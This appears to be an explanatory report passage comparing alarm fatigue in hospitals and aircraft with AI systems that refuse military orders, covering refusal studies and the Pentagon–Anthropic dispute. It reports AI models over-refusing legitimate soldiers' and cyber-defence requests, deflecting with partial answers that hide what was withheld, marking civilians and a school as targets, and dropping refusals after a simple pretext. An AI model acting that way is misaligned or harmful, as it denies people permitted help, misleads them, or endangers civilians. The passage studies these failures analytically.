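- A children's cardiology unit reduced alarm notifications from 71 to 22 per monitored bed each day over three and a half years, with no rise in safety events, according to Philips (2026), which sells patient monitors.
- An intensive care unit changed its monitors' default settings, switched off several alarms and gave nurses standard training. The title of the resulting paper, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue*, states the outcome.
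- After nurses attended workshops, the false share of alarms in another study fell from 79.5% to 48.9%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. But the number of true alarms nearly doubled, from about 141 to 262, so the patients may simply have been sicker.

The disappointing intensive care project suggests that people may remain tired of alarms even after the settings improve. Staff may do better to identify which patients' monitors produce the most alarms. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (2018) reports that only 0.5% to 1% of alarms on children's wards require action, and that between 9% and 25% of patients account for most alarms. Adjusting the settings for those patients could remove many alarms without making the monitors less sensitive for everyone else.

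### Warnings that state how likely the danger is

A designer can also leave the detector as it is and change what it reports. An ordinary alarm has one threshold, so it sounds the same whether the evidence barely crosses it or far exceeds it. A likelihood alarm has two or more thresholds, so it can indicate whether a danger is possible or probable. Sorkin and colleagues published a paper on such displays in 1988.

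The invented headquarters shows how this could help. Its AI system refused about 209 orders, and 9 of those refusals were correct. Suppose that the system issued a mild caution at its present threshold and a strong objection at the stricter threshold with a false-refusal rate of 0.1%:

| Message | Number issued | Number correct | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong objection | about 16 | 6 | 37% |
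| Mild caution | about 193 | 3 | 1.6% |

A commander who considers a wrongful act ten times as bad as a needless halt had good reason to ignore all 209 messages when they looked the same. That commander should now yield to the strong objections, because yielding is the better choice whenever a wrongful act is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a needless halt. This would stop six unlawful orders instead of none, even though the detector is no more accurate, and would needlessly halt about ten lawful ones. The three unlawful orders among the cautions would still go ahead unless someone checked them.

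Experiments only partly support this reasoning. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* reports that earlier studies found three-stage alarms could guide people's behaviour and make their decisions more accurate. However, Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit when they gave student pilots a three-level collision warning instead of a two-level one. Those pilots had a display of the surrounding traffic, so they may have been able to judge the danger without the extra level. A graded alarm is probably more useful to someone who cannot check every alarm and must choose which to investigate.

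### A block on a dangerous prescription

Doctors override most drug alerts, so Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested software that blocked the order instead. It blocked orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which began in August 2006.

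The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. In one group, the software blocked orders for the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the clinician to warn of the risk, as was already normal practice.

Clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. They used the second option for only seven alerts. Penn Medicine calls the block a "nearly hard stop" because the researchers deliberately made it inconvenient to override.

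A response counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded successfully to 111 of 194 blocks (57%). In the other group, they did so in 20 of the 148 cases (13.5%) where the software would have blocked the order. The success rate was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

The block also delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it when it was needed to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Their medical records showed no harm from the delays, but the ethics board considered them serious enough to stop the trial early. The board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to deny the block to the control group, because the block seemed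 certain to work.

#### How the trial resembles an AI refusal

The trial counted it as a success whether a doctor dropped a dangerous order or gave up on a necessary treatment. An armed force would make the same mistake if it counted every refusal that a commander accepted as a success. It would need to find out what happened to the blocked missions as well as how often commanders gave in.

The 194 blocks involved only 52 patients, nearly four each, so clinicians seem to have often tried again even though the block had few ways round it. The researchers did not establish how many cases of bleeding it prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harm. The board could examine the records of four patients whose treatment was delayed, but nobody could identify a patient who had avoided a haemorrhage. Similarly, a commander could name the platoon that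 went without support after a false refusal, while civilians saved by a correct refusal might never know about it.

A block might have caused fewer delays if it had also alerted a pharmacist who had to resolve the case within an hour, so the delays don't show that all blocks are a bad idea. An AI refusal could similarly go to a lawyer with a deadline for reviewing it, so that a lawful order would not stay blocked because a busy officer had moved on to the next task.

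### Automatic recovery in fighter aircraft

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, takes control from the pilot and pulls the jet up when it predicts that the jet is about to hit the ground, yet pilots appear to like it. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, three-quarters of F-16 fatalities happen when a jet flies into terrain, and the system could prevent 98% of those.

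The system acts only when impact is imminent, so a pilot who flies low on purpose and climbs in time should not notice it, according to DefenceTalk. Defence Blog notes that the recovery starts automatically but the pilot can override it. Fighter Sweep describes a student pilot who lost control at about 17,000 feet. The system began its recovery at 8,760 feet, with the jet travelling at 652 knots, and the episode took just under 30 seconds.

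Before the Air Force relied on the system, testers made 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The Air Force Research Laboratory, in an undated count, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. A journalist for Fighter Sweep interviewed several current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked it. These interviews are weaker evidence than a survey of a random sample, and pilots with doubts may not have volunteered them.

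Like a microwave oven's interlock, Auto GCAS prevents only what hardly anyone wants to do. An AI system that stops a commander from mistakenly firing on friendly troops would do the same. But good timing alone would not make commanders welcome a system that blocks a strike they still want after hearing the objection.

Bateman proposed a similar system for airliners. According to AeroSafety World, it would wait several seconds after the last warning and take over only if the pilots had not responded properly. It should activate unnecessarily on fewer than one in a million flights. Bateman wanted to keep a switch for disabling it until it had worked without trouble on millions of flights, and he thought pilots would be right to distrust it until then.

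An AI system would struggle to meet that standard. It would need a d′ of about 6.0, compared with 3.3 in the invented headquarters, to refuse only one in a million lawful orders while catching nine in ten unlawful ones. Testers would have to give it about three million lawful orders without a false refusal to be 95% confident that it had achieved that rate.

### Battle short

Armed forces already build authorised overrides into some equipment. A "battle short" switch keeps a machine running in combat when its protective devices would otherwise shut it down. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, from a training manual for US Navy fire controlmen, who maintain weapons-control equipment, describes the switch on computers, where it bypasses the interlocks that cut the power in case of overheating. Normally only a battle would justify this, because a crew may then prefer ruining a computer to losing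 the use of it during an attack.

The battle short switch bypasses the shutdown but can leave the warning on. Some of the computers have a horn that sounds when they overheat. On one military generator, a light comes on whenever battle short is active, according to its technical manual, *TM 9-6115-668-13*. On the locomotive Tangmere, by contrast, the lights and horn worked as usual after the crew had bypassed the brakes. An AI system with a battle short setting could stop refusing orders but still object to them, and could show everyone in the headquarters that the refusals were off.

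However, a light or a horn does not record who used the switch or why. That may be acceptable for a generator, since the crew mainly risks its own equipment and safety. A setting that suspended an AI system's refusals would put civilians at risk too, so it would also need a time limit and a working log, both of which Tangmere lacked.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Evidence that it helped | Main cost |
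|---|---|---|
| Terrain database | Unwanted warnings fell from 3.10 to 0.03 per 1,000 flights in fully updated aircraft | Constant updates, and poor results where obstacles move |
| Fewer monitor alarms | Alarms on one unit fell from 88,000 to 10,000 a week, and nurses reportedly responded quickly | Possible misses among the silenced alarms |
| Likelihood alarms | Better decisions in some experiments, no benefit in another | Users may ignore real dangers with a low grade |
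| Nearly hard stop | Clinicians dropped 57% of blocked orders, compared with 13.5% in the control group | Delayed treatment for four patients |
| Auto GCAS | 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved | Extensive testing, and a brief loss of control for the pilot |
| Battle short | Equipment can keep running in combat | Damage that the interlocks would have prevented |

Of these remedies, only the nearly hard stop was tested in a randomised trial in real use, and only it was withdrawn because of harm. The others may have caused harm that nobody looked for. Strom and his colleagues checked for delays every month, but a hospital that relies on incident reports may not learn that it silenced an alarm a patient needed.

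The remedies also change who is responsible for a mistake. If a hospital silences an alarm, the people who chose the settings share the blame for a miss. A graded warning shifts more of the responsibility to the user, who knew the danger was probable and went ahead. A block makes its designers partly responsible for delays, and a battle short switch returns the decision to the crew. A supplier that wanted to avoid blame could therefore have its AI system attach a mild caution to nearly every order. The commander, having been warned, would then be responsible for any unlawful strike but would have no better idea which orders to stop.

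## Studies of AI systems that refuse or object

Researchers have begun to measure how often AI models refuse legitimate requests, much as engineers once counted unwanted ground-proximity warnings. Some models refused nearly every question soldiers might ask about violence, while others marked civilians as targets without objecting. These results come from different models and tasks, so nobody can combine them to work out what share of refusals would be correct in a real headquarters.

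### Legitimate questions that models refused

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without help from AI. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if the model declined for reasons of safety or policy, and as a deflection if it gave only a generic reply or changed the subject.

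Of the 31 models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions (66.7%) and GPT-5 Nano the fewest (1.5%). The median model answered 28.5%, and only three answered more than half. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest outright refusal rate, at 98.2%.

The researchers asked the veterans for realistic and common questions, but also for questions that a model might treat as unsafe, so these rates don't measure how often models refuse in ordinary use. A staff officer also needs weather summaries and drafts of supply requests, which a model has little reason to refuse. If one request in 50 resembled the veterans' questions, and a model refused all of those and nothing else, its overall refusal rate would be 2%.

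The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and would benefit if armed forces thought that ordinary models refuse too much. They have kept the veterans' questions private, so outsiders cannot judge whether every question was legitimate, although US military personnel may ask to audit them. But the company also published an embarrassing result. Its EdgeRunner 20B model, already adapted for military use, refused 96.7% of the questions, almost as many as the OpenAI model it started from (97.0%). The researchers later reduced their model's refusals, but it then performed somewhat worse on other military tasks.

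xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions when it answered directly and 83.3% when it reasoned first. This is only one pair of results, but it suggests that having a model reason about an order first won't necessarily make its refusals more accurate.

To count refusals, the researchers first had an AI judge classify every response, but it marked many full answers as refusals, apparently because the violent content triggered the judge's own safety behaviour. They solved this by having software search for typical refusal phrases and sending the judge only the responses that contained one. An armed force that used one AI system to log another's refusals could make the same mistake and greatly overestimate how often its system refused.

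The test also can't measure whether a model refuses correctly, because every question was meant to be legitimate. A model that would answer any request, even one to plan a massacre, would get a perfect score.

### Cyber defence under pressure

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams made to AI models while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US competition. The students used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. If the AI system in the invented headquarters refused lawful orders at that rate, it would halt about 1,200 of them, and fewer than 1% of its refusals would be correct.

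The models refused requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests (30.5% compared with 11.2%). Defenders need these words because they have to discuss an attack to stop it. The models also refused most often on some of the students' most urgent tasks. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, but no requests to analyse logs.

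The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation, for example by stating that the student was on the defending team, but only 11.6% of those that did not. The two groups of requests might have differed in other ways, but when the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out the authorisation, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

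The models refused half of the requests that contained both attack-related words and a statement of authorisation. That figure is uncertain because few requests can have contained both. The overall rates imply that only about 120 requests contained the attack-related words and about 135 mentioned authorisation.

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat claims of authorisation as a trick, because people who want to misuse a model often make them. Some suspicion is reasonable if the model cannot check the claim. But a model that became suspicious at any mention of a lawyer's clearance would refuse more often in the cases where a refusal was most likely to be mistaken. A clearance that the model could verify, such as one with a lawyer's digital signature, would avoid this problem.

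Each record contains one request and one reply, so the data do not show whether the students reworded a refused request, switched to another tool or gave up. Developers have since replaced all three models. The newer military tests used different tasks, so they can't show whether the problem with authorisation has shrunk.

### Questions about the law of war

A model might rarely refuse because it knows which acts are lawful. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested that knowledge in 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics rules. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, and many models refused no questions.

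Some of these models also took the veterans' test. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% of the veterans' questions but only 1.3% of those about the law. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions and none about the law. A refusal rate therefore depends as much on the questions as on the model, and a supplier could make the same product appear to refuse often or rarely by choosing the test.

The refusal rates are low partly because Johns and colleagues reviewed the questions by hand to avoid violence, so that alarming words would not trigger refusals. Real orders don't go through such a review. Even in this test, terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", which rules of engagement can hardly avoid, seem to have triggered refusals in two models. The paper's finer breakdowns deserve some caution, because it reports that DeepSeek R1 refused only seven questions but that these refusals fell into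 nine categories.

The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4% correct across the categories, and the weakest, Mistral 7B, averaged 81.1%. The models were better at identifying facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values. That weakness would matter most for the doubtful orders Maurer described.

The multiple-choice format may also make the models look more capable than they are. One question describes a strike that will probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits it. The correct answer is that the strike may go ahead only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and only with feasible precautions. A model can pick that answer from a list of three without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive for destroying a particular bridge. The test contains no unlawful orders, so it cannot show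 whether a model that knows the rule would object when someone was about to break it.

### Requests that models should have questioned

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found the opposite error in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). It tested 14 models from eight developers (EconoTimes, *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests*, 2026), and about half identified military targets at the first request (Terrill, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, 2026).

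In the first of three exercises, the models marked targets in drone images of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. They often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

In the second, the models reported whether people were visible in a drone's images. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the models then received an image of the result. Most models continued the task after seeing casualties.

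The third used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. Many models marked the school as a target. A US strike had hit the school in February 2026 and killed over 150 civilians, most of them children.

When a model refused, a simple pretext about the purpose of the task was usually enough to change its response. Bypassing these refusals took almost no effort, so a commander in a hurry would have little reason to put up with a mistaken refusal, and an officer with an unlawful plan could get around a correct one just as easily.

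The Vals AI results show that many models will take part in such a task without objecting. But Vals AI did not set out to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether they follow the law of war, or how they would perform in the US military's actual procedures, so the results don't show how often a deployed system would mark a civilian.

These models seem far more willing to help than the ones that FitzGerald and colleagues tested. This may be partly because some of them are newer. The newest models in the veterans' test date from late 2025, while Vals AI included GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tasks also differed, since the veterans chose questions that sounded dangerous, while a request to report whether a person is visible in a picture sounds harmless, even if the answer leads to a missile strike.

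Vals AI notes that models typically refuse to make the decision to strike. But a weapons system can divide an attack into small steps and use the model for only some of them. A model that refuses only the last step gives little protection if other software takes that step.

If models respond mainly to how a request sounds, the same model could both refuse a lawful question about terrorist tactics and help with an unlawful attack. Its developer could not correct both errors just by changing the threshold for refusal.

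| Study | What the researchers tested | Main result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| FitzGerald and colleagues | 221 soldiers' questions, chosen as likely to cause refusals | Models answered between 1.5% and 66.7% | How often models refuse in ordinary military use |
| Campbell and colleagues | 2,390 cyber-defence requests | Models refused 12.2% | How models newer than 2024 would respond |
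| Johns and colleagues | 519 questions on military law and ethics | Models refused at most 1.7%, and the best averaged 95.4% correct | Whether a model would object to an unlawful order |
| Vals AI | Target identification in drone and satellite images | Refusals were uncommon, and models often marked civilians | How a deployed system would perform |

### How people respond to a refusal

Several experiments have asked people to judge the wording of a chatbot's refusal. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five kinds of response, including a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, and "partial compliance", which gives general information but no specific guidance. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. In one, people often found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than denials that informed or redirected them. In the other, participants viewed unexplained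 refusals more negatively than responses that gave safe general information and withheld the harmful details.

These results agree with the finding that drivers lost trust after alarms they could not explain. However, the experiments measured how people felt about a response, and a commander might find a refusal polite and informative but still overrule it.

Partial compliance creates what *Let Them Down Easy!* calls "an illusion of compliance", because the response does not state that the model has withheld anything. This is a bigger problem in a headquarters than in a chat window. If an officer asks which buildings near a target are occupied and receives a general paragraph about urban areas, the officer may conclude that the system has no better information. People cannot override or report a refusal they do not know about. Such deflection is already common in some models. In the veterans'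 test, MiniMax M2 deflected 21.3% of the questions.

Models can also refuse because they defer too much to rules. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* mentions research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule even if it is unjust or absurd. A soldier who asked an AI system how to avoid carrying out an unlawful order might get such a refusal, which would make it harder for the soldier to act on their conscience.

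#### Robots that object

In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), 81 people in the United States watched videos of people talking to a robot, which in some versions questioned a request that might be immoral. The participants only watched because the researchers thought it would be unethical to make them ask for something they believed was wrong. Anyone testing how commanders react when a system correctly refuses an unlawful order would face the same problem. Testing false refusals would be easier to justify, since the participants would give only lawful orders.

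*When Robots Say No* (2025) had 54 people, with an average age of 22, rate a robot's responses to unsafe commands in ten short written scenarios. The robot complied, refused out of concern for people, or refused and proposed a safer alternative. These participants were also judging somebody else's command. They had no mission to complete, so they lost nothing when the robot refused.

The same paper's simulations illustrate the trade-off between safety and false refusals. A robot that always complied had an unsafe rate of 70.2%. A simple rule for refusing risky commands reduced this to 25.8%, with about 11 refusals per episode, 91% of them justified. A robot that learned by trial and error reduced the unsafe rate to 0.5%, but it refused about 19 times per episode, and only 78% of those refusals were justified. By these figures, the safest robot was also the most likely to annoy its user, because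 it made about four unjustified refusals per episode, compared with about one under the simple rule.

#### Requests for permission

Many coding agents, which write and run software for their users, request permission before they run a command or change a file. A user who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to read the next one carefully, and may eventually turn the requests off. This would be a cry-wolf effect, with the permission request as the warning.

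However, a high approval rate would not prove that users had stopped reading, because a careful user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. The overrides of drug alerts were ambiguous for the same reason. A better test for coding agents would be to insert an obviously harmful request and see how many users notice it. A military staff could run the same test in an exercise by having the AI system raise a serious, correct objection after a long series of trivial ones.

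None of these studies observed commanders facing false refusals. The military tests involved no commanders, and the chatbot and robot experiments asked people for opinions about short exchanges. The cyber-defence students came closest to that situation, because they had a job to do and opponents attacking them, but the researchers recorded only the models' replies, not what the students did next.

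### The Pentagon and the fear of a refusal

The Pentagon's disputes with AI companies provide some evidence about how a military institution responds to AI that might refuse. In early December 2025, Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States that Anthropic's models could stop. He asked whether the company would refuse to help because of its ban on using the models with autonomous weapons. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that the answer outraged Michael.

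The dispute grew after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic asked Palantir, through which the military used Claude, whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access to Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Michael recalled wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened" in the next such fight and put American forces at risk. CBS News reported that at an event in February, he warned that the military might get used to a company's models and then find in an urgent situation that "we're prevented from using it".

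In these statements, Michael was describing something that might happen, and he did not cite a lawful order that Claude had refused during an operation. His concern therefore does not look like a cry-wolf effect, which requires experience of false alarms. It is more like that of the USS Stark's captain, who said he kept a gun in manual mode because he feared it would fire on friendly aircraft. An institution can decide to remove a safeguard because of one imagined false refusal, if it imagines the consequences would be bad enough.

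The dispute was about contracts as well as refusals. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, whether or not the model would have refused. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic rejected this on 26 February, and on 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally declared the use of Claude a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out this sequence from the later court opinion.

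#### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts have so far reached different results on the two designations. On 27 August 2026, a federal court in California set aside one designation. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

The majority in Washington held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic had argued that it cannot turn Claude off remotely. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old one forever. On this reading, a tendency to refuse could count as a security risk even if the supplier had disclosed it.

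Judge Henderson, who dissented, thought the law applied only to deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, suppliers have a reason to reduce correct refusals along with false ones, because a supplier that has angered its customer may not get a chance to explain which refusals were correct.

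On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The military is replacing Claude without waiting for the courts. In September, Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other companies' models and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Even if Anthropic wins, US commanders may have little reason to go back to Claude.

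Michael also said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. Using several models would protect it against the loss of one supplier, but would also make refusals easier to bypass, because a staff officer could take a refused request to another model. If four models each refused 90% of unlawful orders and made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would carry out about a third of those orders. The four models could protect better than one if the rules required a lawyer to review every order that at least one of them had refused.

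#### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also tried to change how models from its next supplier, OpenAI, behaved. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. It defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that OpenAI designs for national security with "minimal refusal rates".

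OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this. It says it rejected the wording, which the Pentagon had proposed in a draft, and that the final contract does not include it. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. The public cannot check, because the government blacked out the corresponding passage in the agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February. But by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon did ask for such models.

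The motive for the request is understandable. In the veterans' test, the public version of GPT-5.2 refused 95.2% of questions that former soldiers considered legitimate, which a military customer could not accept. By February, three other companies, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026).

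But a target for refusals in general is a poor way to reduce false ones, because it counts correct refusals as failures. A supplier could meet it most easily by removing refusals altogether. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". A contract could instead set a maximum refusal rate for lawful orders and a minimum rate for unlawful ones, and require independent lawyers to write the test orders. The supplier would then have to make the model more accurate to meet both.

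### Is too much deference the larger danger?

Some of this evidence supports people who worry more about commanders believing AI than ignoring it. If many models mark a school as a target without objecting, a commander will see few false objections from them and have little chance to tire of objections. The danger is that the commander will instead treat a model's silence as approval. The Patriot and Gettysburg cases, in which crews trusted faulty systems and fired on friendly aircraft, show how serious that mistake can be.

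Military staff may also be under pressure to use AI whether or not they trust it. One US official told Vincent that members of the official's own team could not enter the office with a product they hadn't run through AI at least once. The official wanted to force them to learn a new skill. The rule requires staff to consult the AI but not to check its answer, which might do no harm for a slide presentation. But even the best models in the test of military law answered about one in every 22 questions wrong, so a staff that accepted every answer would regularly act on bad legal advice.

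Still, commanders who defer to an AI system's recommendations could also ignore its objections, because a recommended target helps them carry out the mission and an objection gets in the way.

Which danger is larger probably depends on the model. If a model refused as often as those that rejected over 90% of the veterans' questions, a commander would soon look for a way around its refusals. There would be no refusals to get around with a model like those that marked targets at the first request, which is the kind the Pentagon has been trying to buy.
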